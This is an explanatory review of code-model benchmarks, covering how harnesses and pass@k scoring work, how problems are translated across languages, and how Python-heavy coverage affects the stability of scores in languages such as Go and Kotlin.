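# Programming-language coverage in code-model benchmarks and the stability of model scores across languages

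## How code benchmarks work and what changes with the programming language

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with software that marks the answers. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure code models, the large language models used to write, complete or repair programs. The result is usually a single number, the share of tasks the model solved.

Most well-known code benchmarks test models on Python. Programmers also work in C++, Java, Go, Kotlin and many other languages, some of which have far less public code to train on than others. Studies sort languages into resource tiers on that basis. A good Python score therefore doesn't show how well the same model writes Go. Cross-language stability is how little a model's results change when the language changes but the task's difficulty stays the same.

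### One function, from prompt to verdict

Every benchmark of this kind has a task, a prompt that presents the task to the model, tests that the model usually does not see, and a harness. The harness is the software that builds the prompt, extracts the code from the answer, compiles it if necessary, runs the tests and records the result.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. One problem is `is_prime`, a function that decides whether a number is prime. The prompt consists of the function's opening line and a docstring, a comment that states the purpose in a sentence and gives seven examples (101 is prime, 6 and 1 are not, and so on). The model writes the rest of the function.

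Chen and colleagues cut off the model's output as soon as it started a new function or class. Current models tend to wrap their code in explanation, so a harness needs a rule for finding the code. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) takes the first code block labelled with the requested language. If there isn't one, it takes the first block of any kind, and if there are no blocks, it takes the whole response. The harness then runs the program in a sandbox, a sealed environment where faulty or malicious code can do no damage. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and a program has to pass every test for its problem.

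Chen and colleagues printed eight attempts at `is_prime` by their model Codex, of which three passed. Four of the five failures return "true" for 1 because they check for divisors from 2 upwards and find none, although the prompt gives the right answer for 1. The fifth is a to-do comment with no code under it.

One of the three passing programs is also wrong. It handles 1 as a special case but not 0, so it classifies 0 as prime. Evidently no test tried 0. HumanEval+, a later version, is meant to catch such errors. It adds roughly 764 tests to each problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026).

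A harness can also fail a correct program. While building theirs, Rua and colleagues found 15 rejected solutions whose output differed from what was expected only in formatting, letter case or line order. Their audit led to 21 fixes in the comparison and extraction code. Such errors can distort comparisons between languages because part of the harness is specific to each language. A bug in the Kotlin part, for example, can make a model seem worse at Kotlin than it is.

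### HumanEval, MBPP and saturation

Python was a natural first choice for HumanEval, because Chen and colleagues had trained Codex on 159 GB of Python files from GitHub. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published problems. A model may remember benchmark problems or solutions it saw in training, a defect known as contamination. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem, while GPT-3, a general language model of the time, solved none.

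A month later, *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 Python tasks that crowdworkers wrote at a beginner's level. A typical task is one sentence long and comes with three tests and a five-line solution. The prompt includes the tests. The largest model in the study solved 59.6% of the problems when given 80 attempts at each.

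MBPP was also an early example of how task wording affects scores. Some of the crowdworkers' questions were ambiguous, such as one about the number of squares in a rectangle, so Austin and colleagues edited a subset. On 100 problems that appear in both the original and edited versions, the score rose from 63% to 79% with no change in programming language. That 16-point increase is as large as many of the differences that people attribute to programming languages.

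HumanEval and MBPP have become too easy. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to the maximum and the scores no longer reliably separate those models. They say HumanEval saturated rapidly. In *Multi-LCB*, Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) describe HumanEval, MBPP and similar sets as "largely saturated". *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) still uses both sets but calls them easy by 2025 standards. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a two-point lead is a difference of about three problems.

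### pass@k

Code models usually sample their answers with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a correct program one time and a wrong one the next. The standard score, pass@k, is therefore the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all the tests, averaged over the benchmark's problems.

Running exactly k attempts and checking whether any of them passed gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number of attempts, n, count the c attempts that pass, and calculate

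$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{problems}}{\mathbb{E}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random without replacement from the n, all fail. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one works.

For `is_prime`, 3 of the 8 attempts pass, so n = 8 and c = 3. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, so pass@1 is 3/8, or 0.375. With k = 2 there are 28 possible pairs of attempts, and 10 of them contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 10/28, or 0.643. With k = 3 there are 56 possible groups, and 10 contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 10/56, or 0.821. From k = 6 onwards pass@k is 1, because only five attempts failed and any group of six or more must include a pass.

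Chen and colleagues' formula is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true probability. A simpler calculation uses the measured pass@1 directly, giving 1 − (1 − 0.375)² = 0.609 for two attempts. This estimate is too low on average because it amounts to drawing with replacement, so it can pick the same failed attempt twice and count it as two separate tries. Chen and colleagues found that the error does not fully disappear even when n is more than five times k.

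A model's score depends heavily on k, the number of attempts it gets per task. Codex solved 28.8% of tasks with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. But a user would get the second result only by picking out a correct program from the 100, which in practice requires already having the tests. Comparisons between languages therefore mostly use pass@1, the share of tasks for which the first generated program is correct.

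Studies measure even pass@1 in different ways. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* uses a single answer generated without randomness, while Ivanova and colleagues average ten runs with a little randomness. Larger values of k suit short functions, where ten or twenty independent attempts take little computation. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) argues that the method does not carry over to long tasks in whole repositories, where each attempt takes a lot of computation.

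### The same function in five languages

Here is the opening line of `is_prime` in each language:

```
Python    def is_prime(n):
C++       bool is_prime(long long n)
Java      static boolean isPrime(long n)
Go        func isPrime(n int64) bool
Kotlin    fun isPrime(n: Long): Boolean
```

The Python line doesn't declare the type of `n`. The other four do, which also means deciding how large `n` can be. A Java `int` can't exceed 2,147,483,647, whereas Python's integers grow as needed. One contest problem in *Multi-LCB* has inputs of up to 4 × 10¹². Python needs no special handling for numbers this large, but a Java program that reads the input into an `int` fails even if its algorithm is good.

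Programs in four of the languages must also be compiled before the tests can run. A compiler translates the whole program and rejects it if, for example, the types do not match. C++ and Go compile to machine code, while Java and Kotlin usually compile to an intermediate code that the Java virtual machine translates further as the program runs. Python's interpreter checks the syntax and then starts running the program, so a type error appears only if a test reaches the faulty line.

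The Codex attempt that contained no code runs in Python, but it returns nothing and so gets the answer wrong. The Java, Go and Kotlin compilers reject the equivalent program because a function declared to return a true-or-false value has no return statement. C++ compilers commonly accept it with a warning, but its behaviour when run is undefined. Go is stricter still and also rejects programs with an unused import or local variable.

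The compiler version also matters. Ivanova and colleagues give their Java version as OpenJDK 21 in the body of the paper but as OpenJDK 8 in the appendix. Since Java 10, programmers have been able to write `var` in place of a variable's type, and a program that does so compiles under OpenJDK 21 but not under OpenJDK 8.

Standard libraries differ in smaller ways. One of the correct Codex attempts tests every odd divisor up to the square root in a single Python expression. A Go version would normally write out the loop, import the `math` package and explicitly convert the number to floating point before taking the root. Kotlin needs a similar conversion. These steps are easy, but each gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

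Tests also need to be adapted to each language. Checking that a function returns 10 can take one line in Python but takes several in Java. Ivanova and colleagues avoid translating tests by having every program read its input as text and print its answer, so the same tests work for all languages. The output format then has to be specified, because the value true prints as `True` in Python, `true` in Java and, by default, `1` in C++.

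One command can compile a single file. Larger projects need a build tool, such as CMake for C++ or Gradle for Java and Kotlin, and a configuration mistake can stop the whole project from building. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models and coding agents on writing whole repositories in Python, JavaScript, Java, Go and C++. Repositories that built typically passed a high proportion of their tests, but the best method got only 31.0% of repositories entirely right.

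Languages also differ in speed. On one memory-heavy program, Rua and colleagues found that the median Python solution took about 51 times as long to run as the median C++ solution. Ivanova and colleagues allow six seconds per test in every language, so a C++ program can pass with a much less efficient algorithm than a Python program can. However, they report noticeably more timeouts in Java, Rust and Go. Language speed cannot be the reason, at least for Rust and Go, which normally run much faster than Python. They guess that the models sometimes write inefficient programs in those languages.

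### The possible verdicts

Harnesses differ in their labels, but these five are common:

| Verdict | Meaning | How `is_prime` could earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Every test passed | Correct answer for every number tested |
| Wrong answer | The program ran but gave a wrong result | Returns "true" for 1 |
| Compile error | The compiler rejected the program before any test | A Go version imports `math` and never uses it |
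| Runtime error | The program crashed during a test | The loop starts at 0 and divides by zero |
| Time limit exceeded | The program ran for too long | Tries every divisor of a twelve-digit prime |

Rua and colleagues add a verdict for exceeding the memory limit and count an answer in the wrong language as a failure. Pass@1 gives every failure a zero, so a model that cannot write code to find primes scores the same as one that leaves an unused import in a Go file, even though the second error takes only a one-line fix.

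In *Multi-LCB*, wrong answers are the largest group of errors in almost every language and for almost every model, so most failures are failures of the algorithm. Compile errors are much more common in C++, Java, Rust and Go than in Python, which rejects few programs before running them. Ivanova and colleagues blame syntax and types for weak results in Rust and C++. The two findings are compatible, because compile errors can account for most of the gap between these languages and Python even if wrong answers make up most of the failures in each.

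### Three meanings of stability

Calling a model "stable across languages" may mean that it scores similarly in each one. *Multi-LCB* reports scores for two open-weight models from 2025 on the same recent contest problems. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, at medium reasoning effort, scored 71.1% in Python, 72.3% in C++, 70.4% in Java, 69.9% in Go and 71.0% in Kotlin. The thinking version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 74.0% in Python, 75.8% in C++, 73.9% in Java, 56.7% in Go and 67.7% in Kotlin. By this standard, only GPT-OSS-120B is stable across the five languages.

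Stable scores can instead mean that the ranking of models stays the same across languages. The ranking changes here, because the Qwen model leads in Python, C++ and Java, and GPT-OSS-120B leads in Go and Kotlin. The Python lead is about three points, hardly more than the variation from run to run, while the gap in Go is 13 points. Someone who chose between the two for Go work by their Python scores would pick the weaker model. Rankings can also stay the same while scores change, as they would if every model scored ten points lower in Go.

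In the strictest sense, stability means that a model solves the same problems in every language. A model that solves five out of ten problems in Python and the other five in Go scores 50% in both languages, but its result differs on every problem. Detecting this requires a benchmark with identical problems in every language and published results for each problem.

All three are easy to satisfy when the problems are too easy. Rua and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra solved 99.7% of 99 LeetCode problems posed in seven languages, which did not include Go or Kotlin. That is about two misses in 693 attempts, so scores could hardly differ between languages. They might still differ on harder problems.

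## How much code and how many benchmark tasks each language has

By researchers' counts, Python has more public code than any other programming language and is tested by the most benchmarks. Go and Kotlin have almost the same amount of public code, but more benchmarks include Go.

### Public code in 646 languages

*A Taxonomy of Programming Languages for Code Generation* (Raihan, Newman and Zampieri, 2026) counts the code in seven public collections that developers use to train or test code models. Of these, The Stack v2 and RefineCode each cover more than 600 languages, while CodeSearchNet covers six.

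They merged the collections, removed exact copies of files and assigned each file a language from its extension, such as `.go` for Go or `.kt` for Kotlin. They then counted tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads, using the tokenizer of an older code model called StarCoder. The total came to 7.63 trillion tokens in 646 languages, which they sorted into four resource tiers:

| Tier | Tokens per language | Languages | Share of all tokens | Examples |
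|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 billion or more | 12 | 74.6% | Python, Java, C++, TypeScript, Ruby |
| Medium | 10 to 100 billion | 49 | 19.0% | Go, Kotlin, Swift, Rust |
| Low | 1 to 10 billion | 122 | 5.5% | Elixir, Julia, OCaml, Fortran |
| Scarce | Under 1 billion | 463 | 1.0% | Ada, COBOL, Zig |

Python has 1,543 billion tokens, about 20% of the total. Java has 569 billion, C++ 432 billion, Go 93 billion and Kotlin 86 billion. Python has about 17 times as much code as Go and 18 times as much as Kotlin.

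The tier boundaries are round numbers and don't correspond to gaps in the data. Shell, with 107 billion tokens, is in the high tier with Python, which has 14 times as many. Go has only slightly fewer tokens than Shell but is in the medium tier.

Sorting files by extension is easy but imprecise. For instance, C and C++ both use `.h` for header files. Jupyter notebooks, which mostly contain Python, count as a separate language with 82 billion tokens. The 646 "languages" also include public keys, e-mails, `robots.txt` files and Python error messages, so the number of scarce languages depends partly on how many obscure file formats are on the list.

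A bigger problem is that the token figures look like estimates. In the full table, each language's token count is its number of files multiplied by 10,000. Python's 154,281,537 files become 1,542.8 billion tokens, and Kotlin's 8,616,859 become 86.2 billion. The ten rarest languages have 202 files between them and, according to the paper, roughly 2.02 million tokens. It isn't credible that files in every language average exactly 10,000 tokens.

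The total of 7.63 trillion tokens also looks too high. Three of the seven collections have a stated size in tokens, totaling 2.1 trillion before deduplication. The largest of the other four is one terabyte, or about 320 billion tokens at StarCoder's ratio of tokens to bytes, so all seven together account for less than half of the total.

The taxonomy is therefore safer to read as a ranking by number of files. The order is probably about right, but the tiers are less certain. If the true figures were a third of the printed ones, six of the twelve languages in the high tier, including TypeScript and Ruby, would drop out of it. Go and Kotlin would stay in the medium tier with about 30 billion tokens each.

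Even an exact count of these collections would omit much of a current model's training. It covers only public code and doesn't measure how often developers repeat or skip each language during training. It also excludes synthetic code, which other models write, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for writing programs that pass tests. For example, a company could train a model on millions of Kotlin exercises that the count would not include.

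Raihan and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including the file extensions and the choice of cut-offs, but argue that none of them changes the overall imbalance between languages. This is hard to dispute for public code, where Python has over 1,600 times as many files as Ada.

Python's share of public code does not by itself explain why models default to Python when the prompt names no language. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), models chose Python for at least 93.5% of tasks on all but one benchmark. A model that reproduced the mix of public code would choose it about a fifth of the time.

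### Benchmarks and tasks in each language

The largest census of code benchmarks is in *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which covers 672 benchmarks from 2014 to 2025. Of these, 409 include Python, 229 include Java and 160 include C++. The paper gives Python's share as 71.5%, but 409 is 61% of 672. The 71.5% figure matches a total of 572, which appears elsewhere in the paper and may be left over from an earlier version.

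A smaller survey, *Software Development Life Cycle Perspective* (2025), gives the same order, with Python in 103 benchmarks, Java in 65 and C or C++ in 60. Go is in a group of languages with 13 to 33 benchmarks each, and most of the remaining languages have fewer than ten. *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering* (2025) lists Kotlin among the languages with few benchmarks. It describes these languages as newer or domain-specific, although the list includes Ruby, which is as old as Java.

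Benchmark coverage is growing for some languages. Cao and colleagues found only a few Rust benchmarks from before 2024, then 27 new ones in 2024 and 29 in 2025.

Code-review benchmarks test whether a model can assess or improve a proposed code change. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) reports that Java was the most common language in the older datasets, followed by C at about 13% and Python at about 12%. In the newer datasets, Java's share is about 34%, and Go appears in 15%.

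These surveys give a benchmark with 20 tasks the same weight as one with 2,000. Counting tasks instead changes the order of the languages. In *SWE-Compass*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,480 tasks from five benchmarks that use real software repositories. Python accounted for 71.7% of the tasks, Go 13.5% and JavaScript 8.7%. All other languages, including C++ and Java, shared the remaining 6% or so, although Java is second in both censuses of benchmarks.

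Yang and colleagues' comparison table lists 15 benchmarks as of September 2026, including their own PolyCodeEval. Eight of them cover a single language. The three that cover more than ten languages all test small pieces of code, and one of these compares the text of the answer with a reference instead of running it. The benchmarks in the table that require a whole repository cover one, two or five languages. Xu and colleagues compare seven benchmarks. Three are entirely in Python, and the other four cover between four and ten languages.

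Neither table names the languages, so finding out about Go and Kotlin means looking up individual benchmarks. *Web-Bench* (2025) gives the languages of HumanEval-X and HumanEvalPack, two versions of HumanEval that people translated by hand. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* does the same for MBXP, which extends MBPP. Three more recent benchmarks also publish their languages: *AutoCodeBench* (2025), which has between 57 and 106 tasks in each of 20 languages, and two that use problems from the practice site LeetCode, *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) and *EvoCodeBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). With CrossCodeEval, a test of code completion across several files, and four benchmarks already mentioned, that makes eleven:

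| Benchmark | Languages | Go | Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossCodeEval | 4 | No | No |
| HumanEval-X | 5 | Yes | No |
| PolyCodeEval | 5 | Yes | No |
| EvoCodeBench | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| HumanEvalPack | 6 | Yes | No |
| PerfArena | 7 | No | No |
| SWE-Compass | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| MBXP | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-LCB | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Beyond Pass Rate | 12 | Yes | No |
| AutoCodeBench | 20 | Yes | Yes |

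Nine of the eleven benchmarks include Go and five include Kotlin. The sample isn't random and leaves out the many benchmarks that cover only one language, so both rates must be much lower across all code benchmarks. *Beyond Pass Rate* omits Kotlin even though LeetCode accepts it and Zhang and colleagues submit Kotlin programs there. Python, unusually, has the fewest problems in *Beyond Pass Rate*, 1,728 compared with 2,596 for Go.

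### Why the coverage leans towards Python

Python leads partly because many later benchmarks are translations of HumanEval and MBPP, which were written for Python. MultiPL-E, for example, covers 18 other languages. A translation can add Go or Kotlin but rarely drops Python, so Python tends to gain another benchmark whenever someone sets out to test other languages. This is the best-documented cause of Python's lead because the papers record which benchmarks they translated. The older code-review datasets, in which Java led, are not based on HumanEval.

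Building a benchmark in Python first also makes other languages harder to add. Ivanova and colleagues built Multi-LCB from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems that tests models only in Python, even though the contest sites accept many languages. LiveCodeBench's LeetCode problems come with Python starter code tied to the test software. Ivanova and colleagues switched to plain-text input and output because they judged that writing an equivalent template for every language would be unsustainable and error-prone.

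Benchmark designers also choose languages that are already popular. Ivanova and colleagues picked their twelve using four popularity rankings, while also looking for stable tools and a variety of language designs. Xu and colleagues took their ten from discussions on GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, which a language model had labelled by topic and programming language.

Popularity can also influence language coverage indirectly. Xu and colleagues accepted a repository only if it had at least 500 stars, more than 200 forks, more than 1,000 issues and pull requests, and recent activity. These filters probably favour languages with large open-source communities, but the paper doesn't report how many repositories they excluded in each language. *Software Development Life Cycle Perspective* finds that benchmark coverage closely follows popularity. This could be because designers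 used popularity rankings or because tasks are easier to find for popular languages.

Getting code to run also takes work. Xu and colleagues started with about 50,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and tried to build a working environment for each one automatically. About 2% of the builds succeeded. Thirty expert annotators then read the error logs and fixed what they could, which raised the figure to about 8%, or 4,000 environments.

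Each language required its own extra work. Java projects with several modules, Rust workspaces, and C++ projects that build outside their source folder all needed special repairs. Xu and colleagues score model-written tests by how many lines of the program the tests run, but they name tools for measuring this in only three of their ten languages, Python, JavaScript and TypeScript.

This is good evidence that repository benchmarks take a lot of work to build, but weaker evidence that the work explains Python's lead, because the success rates aren't broken down by language. Python projects have dependency problems too, so Python benchmarks may not take any less work. Ivanova and colleagues provide the clearest sign that tools influence the choice of language, since they required each language to have stable support through package managers such as Conda. They don't list any languages that failed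 the requirement.

The last explanation is a feedback loop. Developers of code models want good scores on well-known benchmarks, most of which are in Python, so they train hardest on Python. New benchmarks then use Python because models are strong in it and earlier results exist for comparison. Yang and colleagues state the first half of this loop, that benchmarks determine which behaviours developers optimise, but they treat it as background and don't test it.

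Some results in *Multi-LCB* are consistent with a feedback loop in which benchmarks lead companies to concentrate on Python. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solved 66.0% of the problems in Python and 10.8% of the same problems in Go, while ByteDance's Seed-Coder-8B solved 22.6% in Python and 19.2% in Go. Both companies could draw on the same public code, so the difference probably comes from how they trained their models. But Nvidia may have concentrated on Python for another reason, such as a good supply of Python exercises. The feedback loop is plausible but undocumented, and showing that benchmarks drove the decision would take evidence from inside the companies.

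Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes. They also overlap, since a popular language attracts better tools, and better tools make it easier to write a benchmark.

### Is Kotlin a long-tail language?

Zhang and colleagues include Kotlin in their benchmark as a representative long-tail language, citing the January 2026 TIOBE index, which gives Kotlin 0.97% and Python 22.61%. TIOBE ranks languages by how many search-engine results mention them. Zhang and colleagues reason that such a gap in popularity can lead to a gap in training data, but they don't measure training data.

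Raihan and colleagues count only 7% less code for Kotlin than for Go and put both in the medium tier, whereas Zhang and colleagues class Go as "moderate-resource" and Kotlin as long-tail.

Other languages' positions vary even more between rankings. The table below compares the order in Raihan and colleagues' count with three rankings that Ivanova and colleagues collected in 2025. RedMonk, an analyst firm, ranks languages by combining GitHub activity with Stack Overflow discussion.

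| Language | Public code | TIOBE | GitHub | RedMonk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Java | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| C++ | 6 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| TypeScript | 8 | 37 | 6 | 6 |
| Ruby | 10 | 23 | 8 | 9 |
| Go | 13 | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Kotlin | 14 | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| Rust | 32 | 18 | 13 | 19 |

TypeScript is the strangest case because it is in the top ten on each of the other measures, but TIOBE gave it a 0.28% share in 2025, less than a third of Kotlin's 0.90% at the time. If a share below 1% makes Kotlin a long-tail language, TypeScript is one too.

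Sources also disagree about whether Ruby is low-resource. Joel, Wu and Fard (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation*, define a low-resource language as one with little code available online, and therefore little in training data. They include Ruby because some earlier studies did, but note that one of their sources rates its frequency as medium. Raihan and colleagues place Ruby in the high tier, with 178 billion tokens. Joel and colleagues also used Kotlin as a search term to find papers on low-resource and specialised languages.

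The number of people who use a language is a poor guide to how much code it has. Joel and colleagues cite an industry survey that estimated 3.5 million Rust developers and 2.3 million Ruby developers, but in the count by Raihan and colleagues, Ruby has eight times as much code as Rust. One likely reason is that Ruby is older, so its programmers have had many more years to publish code.

Usage figures help decide which languages a benchmark should cover, because they indicate how many programmers would be affected if models were bad at a language. Developer surveys are better for this than TIOBE, which relies on search results that are only loosely connected to how many people write a language. Python's TIOBE share fell from 26.98% in the 2025 figures to 22.61% in January 2026, but it is unlikely that Python lost a sixth of its users in that time.

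The right measure for building tasks from real projects is the number of repositories that build and have tests. A language can have a lot of public code that is homework, abandoned experiments or copied files, none of which makes a good benchmark task. Rankings of recent GitHub activity can help find candidates. Go ranks third by GitHub activity but 13th by amount of code, which suggests that it has more active projects than the amount of code would imply.

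To study whether a shortage of training data lowers a model's scores, researchers need token counts, ideally from the data that trained that model. Popularity is not an adequate substitute. Comparing Go with Kotlin is especially unhelpful because the two have nearly equal amounts of public code. Julia and OCaml, with about 4 billion tokens each in the same count, would be much better test cases.

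## Benchmarks that pose the same problems in several languages

A same-problem benchmark poses identical problems in every language it covers. If a model solves 74% of them in Python and 57% in Go, the gap can't be due to harder problems in Go. But someone has to convert each problem into a form that works in every language, and a mistake in the conversion can look just like a weakness in the model.

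Early benchmarks of this kind translated Python functions and their tests into other languages, either automatically or by hand. Most newer ones instead test whole programs that read text and print text.

### Translating the tests with a program

Converting a HumanEval or MBPP problem to Java requires translating only the function's opening line (its signature), the description and the tests, which are simple enough for fixed rules to handle. The solution doesn't need translating, because the model is tested on writing it.

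*Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (Athiwaratkun, Gouda et al., 2022) converts MBPP from Python into a dozen other languages, including Go and Kotlin, to create MBXP. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar et al., 2022) uses 18 small translators to convert both HumanEval and MBPP. The JavaScript translator has 45 lines of code and the Swift translator 479. Translators for languages with declared types generally needed more code.

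One MBPP problem asks for the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose k things from n. Its first test is a single line of Python:

```
assert binomial_coeff(5, 2) == 10
```

Converting the problem to Java takes four steps:

1. **Names.** A Java function has to belong to a class, and Java programmers use capitals instead of underscores. The translator creates a class `BinomialCoeff` with a function `binomialCoeff`.
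2. **Types.** The Python signature doesn't give any types, so the translator infers them from the tests. Every value is a whole number, so it chooses `int`. If an argument were whole in one test and a decimal in another, it would choose the more general type.
3. **Description.** The docstring becomes a Java comment, with "Python" changed to "Java" and the example call rewritten.
4. **Tests.** Each assertion becomes a call, a comparison and an error if the two values differ.

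The converted test might look like this, with a Kotlin version for comparison:

```
Java      if (BinomialCoeff.binomialCoeff(5, 2) != 10)
              throw new Exception("test 0 failed");

Kotlin    if (binomialCoeff(5, 2) != 10)
              throw Exception("test 0 failed")
```

The Java test that Athiwaratkun and colleagues print for this example stores the result as an `int` and then calls `equals` on it, which Java doesn't allow. The tests they ran must have been different, because their best model passed 30% of the Java problems.

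The inferred types are also guesses based on a few small numbers. The binomial coefficient of 40 and 20 is 137,846,528,820, which Python can handle but which doesn't fit in Java's `int` or Kotlin's `Int`. Adding a test for this value would mean changing the return type to a longer integer. The existing Kotlin tests would then stop compiling, because Kotlin doesn't allow comparing a `Long` with a plain `10` and needs `10L`.

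Some Python types have no counterpart in certain other languages. Cassano and colleagues had to leave out up to five HumanEval problems when translating into languages such as C++ and Rust, because those problems use types like `Any`, which accepts every kind of value. A Python value that may be a number or `None` is easier to convert, but in Rust, Scala and Swift the translator has to wrap the number 3 as `Some(3)`.

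Translating equality checks causes more trouble than translating types because the mistakes often compile. Python's `==` compares two lists item by item, but Java's `==` checks whether they are the same object in memory, so a Java test that used it would reject every correct program that returned a new list. Kotlin's `==` compares the contents of lists but not of arrays. Comparisons of decimals need a tolerance, since two correct programs can differ in the last digit.

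Orlanski, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring The Impact Of Programming Language Distribution*, tried to address these problems with BabelCode, a framework they built for an experiment on rebalancing training data. BabelCode describes types in its own notation, so the original benchmark doesn't have to be in Python. It treats decimals as equal if they differ by less than a millionth, or a billionth for more precise types. In C#, where `==` also compares objects by identity, it converts both values to text before comparing them. It also tests its own translators by running the generated code, with dummy answers where no real solution exists.

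Orlanski and colleagues report significant errors in MultiPL-E for several languages. They had to leave some problems out of their own benchmark, which keeps 161 of HumanEval's 164 problems and 855 of MBPP's 974.

A faulty test can also pass wrong programs. Athiwaratkun and colleagues tested BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 7.1 billion parameters, on their translated HumanEval. It scored 7.9% in Python and 34.2% in Scala, but only 0.2% in Scala on their translated MBPP. The 13-billion-parameter version of OPT, a model with no dedicated code training, scored 0.6% in Python and 12.4% in Scala on HumanEval. The Scala tests most likely accepted programs they should have rejected, since it isn't credible that these models were several times better at Scala than at Python.

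The wording of a translated prompt also affects scores. Cassano and colleagues measured this with a 2022 version of Codex. Switching from single-line to multi-line comments lowered its score by 3.1 points in PHP but raised it by 1.9 points in Racket. Leaving out the argument names in Perl, which doesn't require them, lowered its score by 8 points, and replacing precise types with `Any` in TypeScript lowered it by 2.5 points. Three of these four changes were larger than the gap between JavaScript and Python, two of the model's best languages. Codex scored 2.3 points higher in JavaScript on the same benchmark, a difference that was not statistically significant.

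### Rewriting the problems by hand

To create HumanEval-X, introduced in *CodeGeeX* (2023), researchers rewrote the prompt, solution and tests of every HumanEval problem by hand in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go. With the Python originals, the benchmark has 820 problem-solution pairs, according to *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024).

A solution in every language makes it possible to check that the tests accept a correct program. HumanEval-X also adapts tests where languages behave differently, for example by changing the expected answer when they round differently. Python rounds 2.5 to 2, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, while Java's `Math.round` gives 3. Keeping the same expected answer would force Java programs to imitate Python's rounding, which would test an obscure fact about Python.

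The drawback is the work. Four languages required 656 rewritten problems, and Kotlin would have needed another 164.

Both approaches are now mostly of historical interest, although translated benchmarks remained in use for years. *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Multilingual Code Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports MultiPL-E scores for Python, Java, C++, TypeScript, JavaScript, PHP and Bash, but not for Go, which MultiPL-E also supports. The main weakness is that HumanEval and MBPP are saturated, and current models may have seen their solutions.

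Translation doesn't remove this contamination, because a model that remembers the Python solution can use it in another language. Athiwaratkun and colleagues found that their Java-only model solved 20% of the Java problems unaided and 36% when the prompt included a Python solution. This weakens Cassano and colleagues' argument that contamination had a negligible effect on Codex because it did as well in some newly translated languages as it did in Python.

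### Replacing functions with text

Programming contests offer newer problems and already accept many languages. On sites such as AtCoder and Codeforces, a contestant's program reads its input as text and prints the answer, which the site compares with the expected text. LiveCodeBench collects problems from these two sites and from LeetCode, and records when each one was published, so researchers can test a model only on problems published after its training data ends. Multi-LCB, by Ivanova and colleagues, poses LiveCodeBench's 1,055 problems in 12 languages.

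In this format, the binomial test has no function name, types or assertion. It is just two pieces of text:

```
Input:    5 2
Output:   10
```

The program has to read the two numbers, calculate 5 × 4 ÷ 2 and print the result. Only the program changes from one language to the next, and the part that reads the input can be as short as this:

```
Python    n, k = map(int, input().split())
C++       cin >> n >> k;
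Java      int n = in.nextInt(), k = in.nextInt();
Go        fmt.Scan(&n, &k)
Kotlin    val (n, k) = readln().split(" ").map { it.toInt() }
```

The Java line also needs a `Scanner` object called `in`, and the C++ and Go lines need variables declared beforehand. The harness runs the program with the input `5 2` and checks that it prints `10`. Adding a language takes little more than a command to compile and run its programs.

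AtCoder and Codeforces problems already ask for a program that reads its input as text, but LeetCode problems ask for a function, so Ivanova and colleagues convert them automatically. In one LeetCode problem, the function receives a list, `enemyEnergies = [3, 2, 2]`, and a number, `currentEnergy = 2`. The converted input has `3 2 2` on the first line and `2` on the second. For a table of numbers, the converter puts the number of rows on the first line. It converts both the examples in the prompt and the hidden tests in this way.

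This only works if each input has one correct output. LiveCodeBench had already removed problems with several valid answers. Ivanova and colleagues inspected about 500 problems by hand and found no inconsistencies caused by language-specific features.

xCodeEval and Ag-LiveCodeBench-X use similar methods. xCodeEval takes all its problems from Codeforces. Ag-LiveCodeBench-X takes the LiveCodeBench problems that already used text for input and output, and adds less common languages such as Lua, R, Julia, OCaml and Fortran.

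### What Multi-LCB found

The main results cover problems from February to May 2025. Ivanova and colleagues ran each model ten times with little randomness and averaged its pass@1 scores. They count 24 open models, but OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models each appear twice, at low and medium reasoning effort, so there are 22 different models, none from 2026. The percentages of problems that models solved at least once in ten runs differ by multiples of about 0.76 points, which implies 131 problems.

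These are the pass@1 scores of three of the models:

| Model | Python | C++ | Java | Go | Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium effort) | 71.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 69.9% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0% | 75.8% | 73.9% | 56.7% | 67.7% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 44.2% | 40.8% | 11.5% | 17.3% |

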